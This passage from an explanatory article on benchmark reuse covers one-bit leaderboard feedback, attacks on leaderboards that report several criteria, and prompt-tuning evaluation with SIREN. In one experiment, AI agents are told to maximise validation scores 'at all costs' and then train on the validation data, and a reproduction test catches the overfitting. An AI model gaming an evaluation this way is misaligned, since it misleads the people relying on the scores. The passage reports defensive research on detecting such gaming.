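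The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight datasets. With 32-token summaries, the reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A match means that the explorer's score was better by at most a relative 5%. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and the other was on CIFAR-10. Summaries of 64 tokens gave the same counts. In a separate test on language modelling, performance held up with 16-token summaries but fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the summary lost details such as the batch size.

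Reproducers with an empty summary did about as well as the explorer's first model, so the summaries carried useful information. But the 5% criterion is lenient on some tasks. On the census and sentiment data, accuracy with an empty summary was within about 3.5% of the best that explorers reached in the one-bit runs described next, so a reproducer could pass without learning anything from the summary. On the gene data the gap was about 21%, which made the test much more demanding.

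### What one bit of feedback guarantees

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. This simpler form of the Ladder publishes no scores and requires no minimum improvement. Explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout set as those that saw exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. The researchers allowed 50 submissions and stopped a run after seven improvements. With the training data and the explorer's random choices fixed, the replies determine everything it does, so each possible sequence of replies leads to one particular model. We can count the models that could become the seventh improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The other six can fall anywhere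 among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives

N = (49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 13,983,816

possibilities, or about 24 bits. The description-length theorem applies, with N as the number of possible messages. The researchers divide the permitted failure rate of 5% equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation cases, the margin for the seventh is

√( log(2N / (0.05/7)) / (2 × 5,000) ) = √(22.09 / 10,000) = 0.047,

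or 4.7 percentage points. For the first improvement N is 1, and the margin is 2.4 points. The seven margins hold together with 95% confidence. If the explorer had seen exact scores, there would have been up to 5,001^49 possible histories before its last submission, and the same method would have given a margin of about 21 points.

Counting replies also gives an upper bound on the information usage. A run can end with at most about 16 million different histories, so the choice of the final model uses at most 16.6 nats. By Russo and Zou's theorem, the average bias is then at most 4.1 points.

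Bertran and colleagues get tighter margins for accurate classifiers by using the fact that an error rate near zero varies less than one near 50%. On CIFAR-10, where the final accuracy score was 94%, the true accuracy is at most 2.5 points lower or 2.0 points higher. Across the five classification datasets, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

### What short summaries show

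The summaries of 32 tokens seem even more restrictive than one-bit feedback, but counting them gives a much weaker guarantee. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are at most V^33 summaries of up to 32 tokens. If V is 100,000, the margin for 5,000 validation cases is

√( (33 log 100,000 + log 40) / 10,000 ) = 0.196,

or nearly 20 percentage points. For 64 tokens it is 27 points. The count treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense, while real summaries mostly name a few familiar methods. A better bound would give probable summaries shorter codes, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to choose those probabilities before seeing the data.

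They use the one-bit bound to certify the true performance of the explorer's models. The bound for summaries applies only to the reproducer's model. They infer from a match between the reproducer and the explorer that the explorer's strategy had a short description, but this gives no confidence interval for the explorer's own model.

Both guarantees also assume that validation data can reach the model only through the replies or the summary. Claude may have seen some of these public datasets in training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorer improved over many rounds and reproducers did worse with very short summaries. On ImageNet, they also prohibited pretrained models to reduce the risk. They acknowledge that only datasets newer than the language model would settle the question.

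The small differences between validation and holdout scores don't show whether the field has overfit to these benchmarks either. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both sets are random halves of evaluation data that researchers have used for many years, so techniques fitted to those images would help on both halves. Claude's training covered these techniques, whereas Arora and Zhang's referee must be ignorant of what people learned from the test set.

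Bertran and colleagues also checked that the method could detect overfitting. They gave explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. On several tasks they used smaller validation sets, and on two they added label noise that rewarded memorisation. The explorers trained on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms.

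They then used summaries of 128 tokens to try to reproduce each checkpoint. The reproducer fell short by more than 5% at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64:

| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

This is good evidence that a failure to reproduce a result can reveal that an agent trained on its validation data. It is weaker evidence about ordinary benchmark reuse, because these agents had access to the examples themselves, as in contamination, while most adaptive overfitting works through scores alone. The cutoff also excluded small effects, so a bias of 1 or 2 points could change the order of a leaderboard without triggering the test.

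### Benchmarks with several criteria

A leaderboard with one score has only one record to beat. Many language model benchmarks now report separate scores for skills such as mathematics, coding and translation, and users can weight them as they like. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi showed in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

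A leaderboard might score models on two criteria and receive three models, in order, with error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the second model beats the first because its average error is 0.4 rather than 0.5, and the third doesn't change the leader. But a user who cares only about the second criterion would rank the third model first, since its error there is 0.1. A leaderboard that serves every user has to report all three results, and each one reveals more about the test set.

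Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest possible series of such records, where each model beats all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting. The capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. An analyst can use a long series to ask arbitrary questions about the data by adding to each model's errors a small amount that depends on the answer. Since every model is the best under some weighting, the leaderboard has to report its score, which reveals the answer.

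They use this to calculate the test set size needed to track the best score to a fixed accuracy under any weighting of the criteria. With k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the size grows like log k. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant multiple of log k, it grows like √k, as it does for unrestricted adaptive questions. In between, the extra test data that adaptivity requires grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores.

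Restricting users to comparisons on one criterion at a time helps, because the requirement then reaches √k only when the number of criteria is of order k, rather than log k. More criteria still mean more feedback, which widens the margin. If an explorer received one-bit feedback on each of ten criteria, with up to seven improvements on each, the margin of 4.7 points from the previous calculation would rise to about 13.

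Allouah and Duchi tested an attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker combines two real models by choosing at random which one answers each question. She submits thousands of these combinations, keeps those that look good, and builds a final one by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack. With single-score feedback, she sees a score only if it is the highest so far. With multi-criteria feedback, she sees a submission's scores on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

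The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap over 250 trials. A false winner is a final combination that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Score gap, several criteria (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
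|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. The single-score version is also vulnerable because it publishes every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8% with a single score but only to 67% with several criteria. Larger margins reduced the share further but can also hide real progress.

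These results are consistent with those of Bertran and colleagues, whose agents were trying to build good models and followed one measure at a time. But a benchmark with many criteria offers many more ways to improve, which weakens the argument that researchers are protected from overfitting because they respond only to clear improvements. The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle mostly concerns single scores, and nobody has yet measured how much ordinary developers overfit to benchmarks with many criteria.

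### Reporting results after tuning a prompt

Developers also use benchmark questions to improve the prompt, or instructions, they give a language model. They try many prompts and report the score of the best one, so they face the same problem as Alice. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for reporting such results without the winner's curse.

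SIREN starts after the search is over, when the developer fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a set of questions that the search didn't use. She splits these questions at random into two halves, uses one half to give each prompt a weight, and calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. She repeats this for ten splits and averages the results. To get a confidence interval, she gives the questions random weights many times and sees how much the result would change. This calculation includes each question's effect on the prompts' weights as well as on the final scores.

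Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using eleven language models, two ways of searching for prompts and four search budgets. They compared it with the usual practice of scoring every prompt on all the questions and reporting the highest score. Averaged over models and budgets, the highest score was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and 0.08 points.

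Not all of this difference is selection bias. The reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighting rule, which weights each shortlisted prompt in proportion to exp(score), the same form as Russo and Zou's rule for choosing at random among high estimates. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a prompt with 35% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and the best prompt may actually perform better than that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and separately compare each method with its own target.

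A developer who wants only the best prompt can use ordinary data splitting instead. Averaging over several splits reduces the noise, but the intervals become less reliable when two prompts are nearly equal and small changes in the data alter the choice. In simulations of such near ties, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time for a rule that always picks the highest score, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with SIREN's gradual weights.
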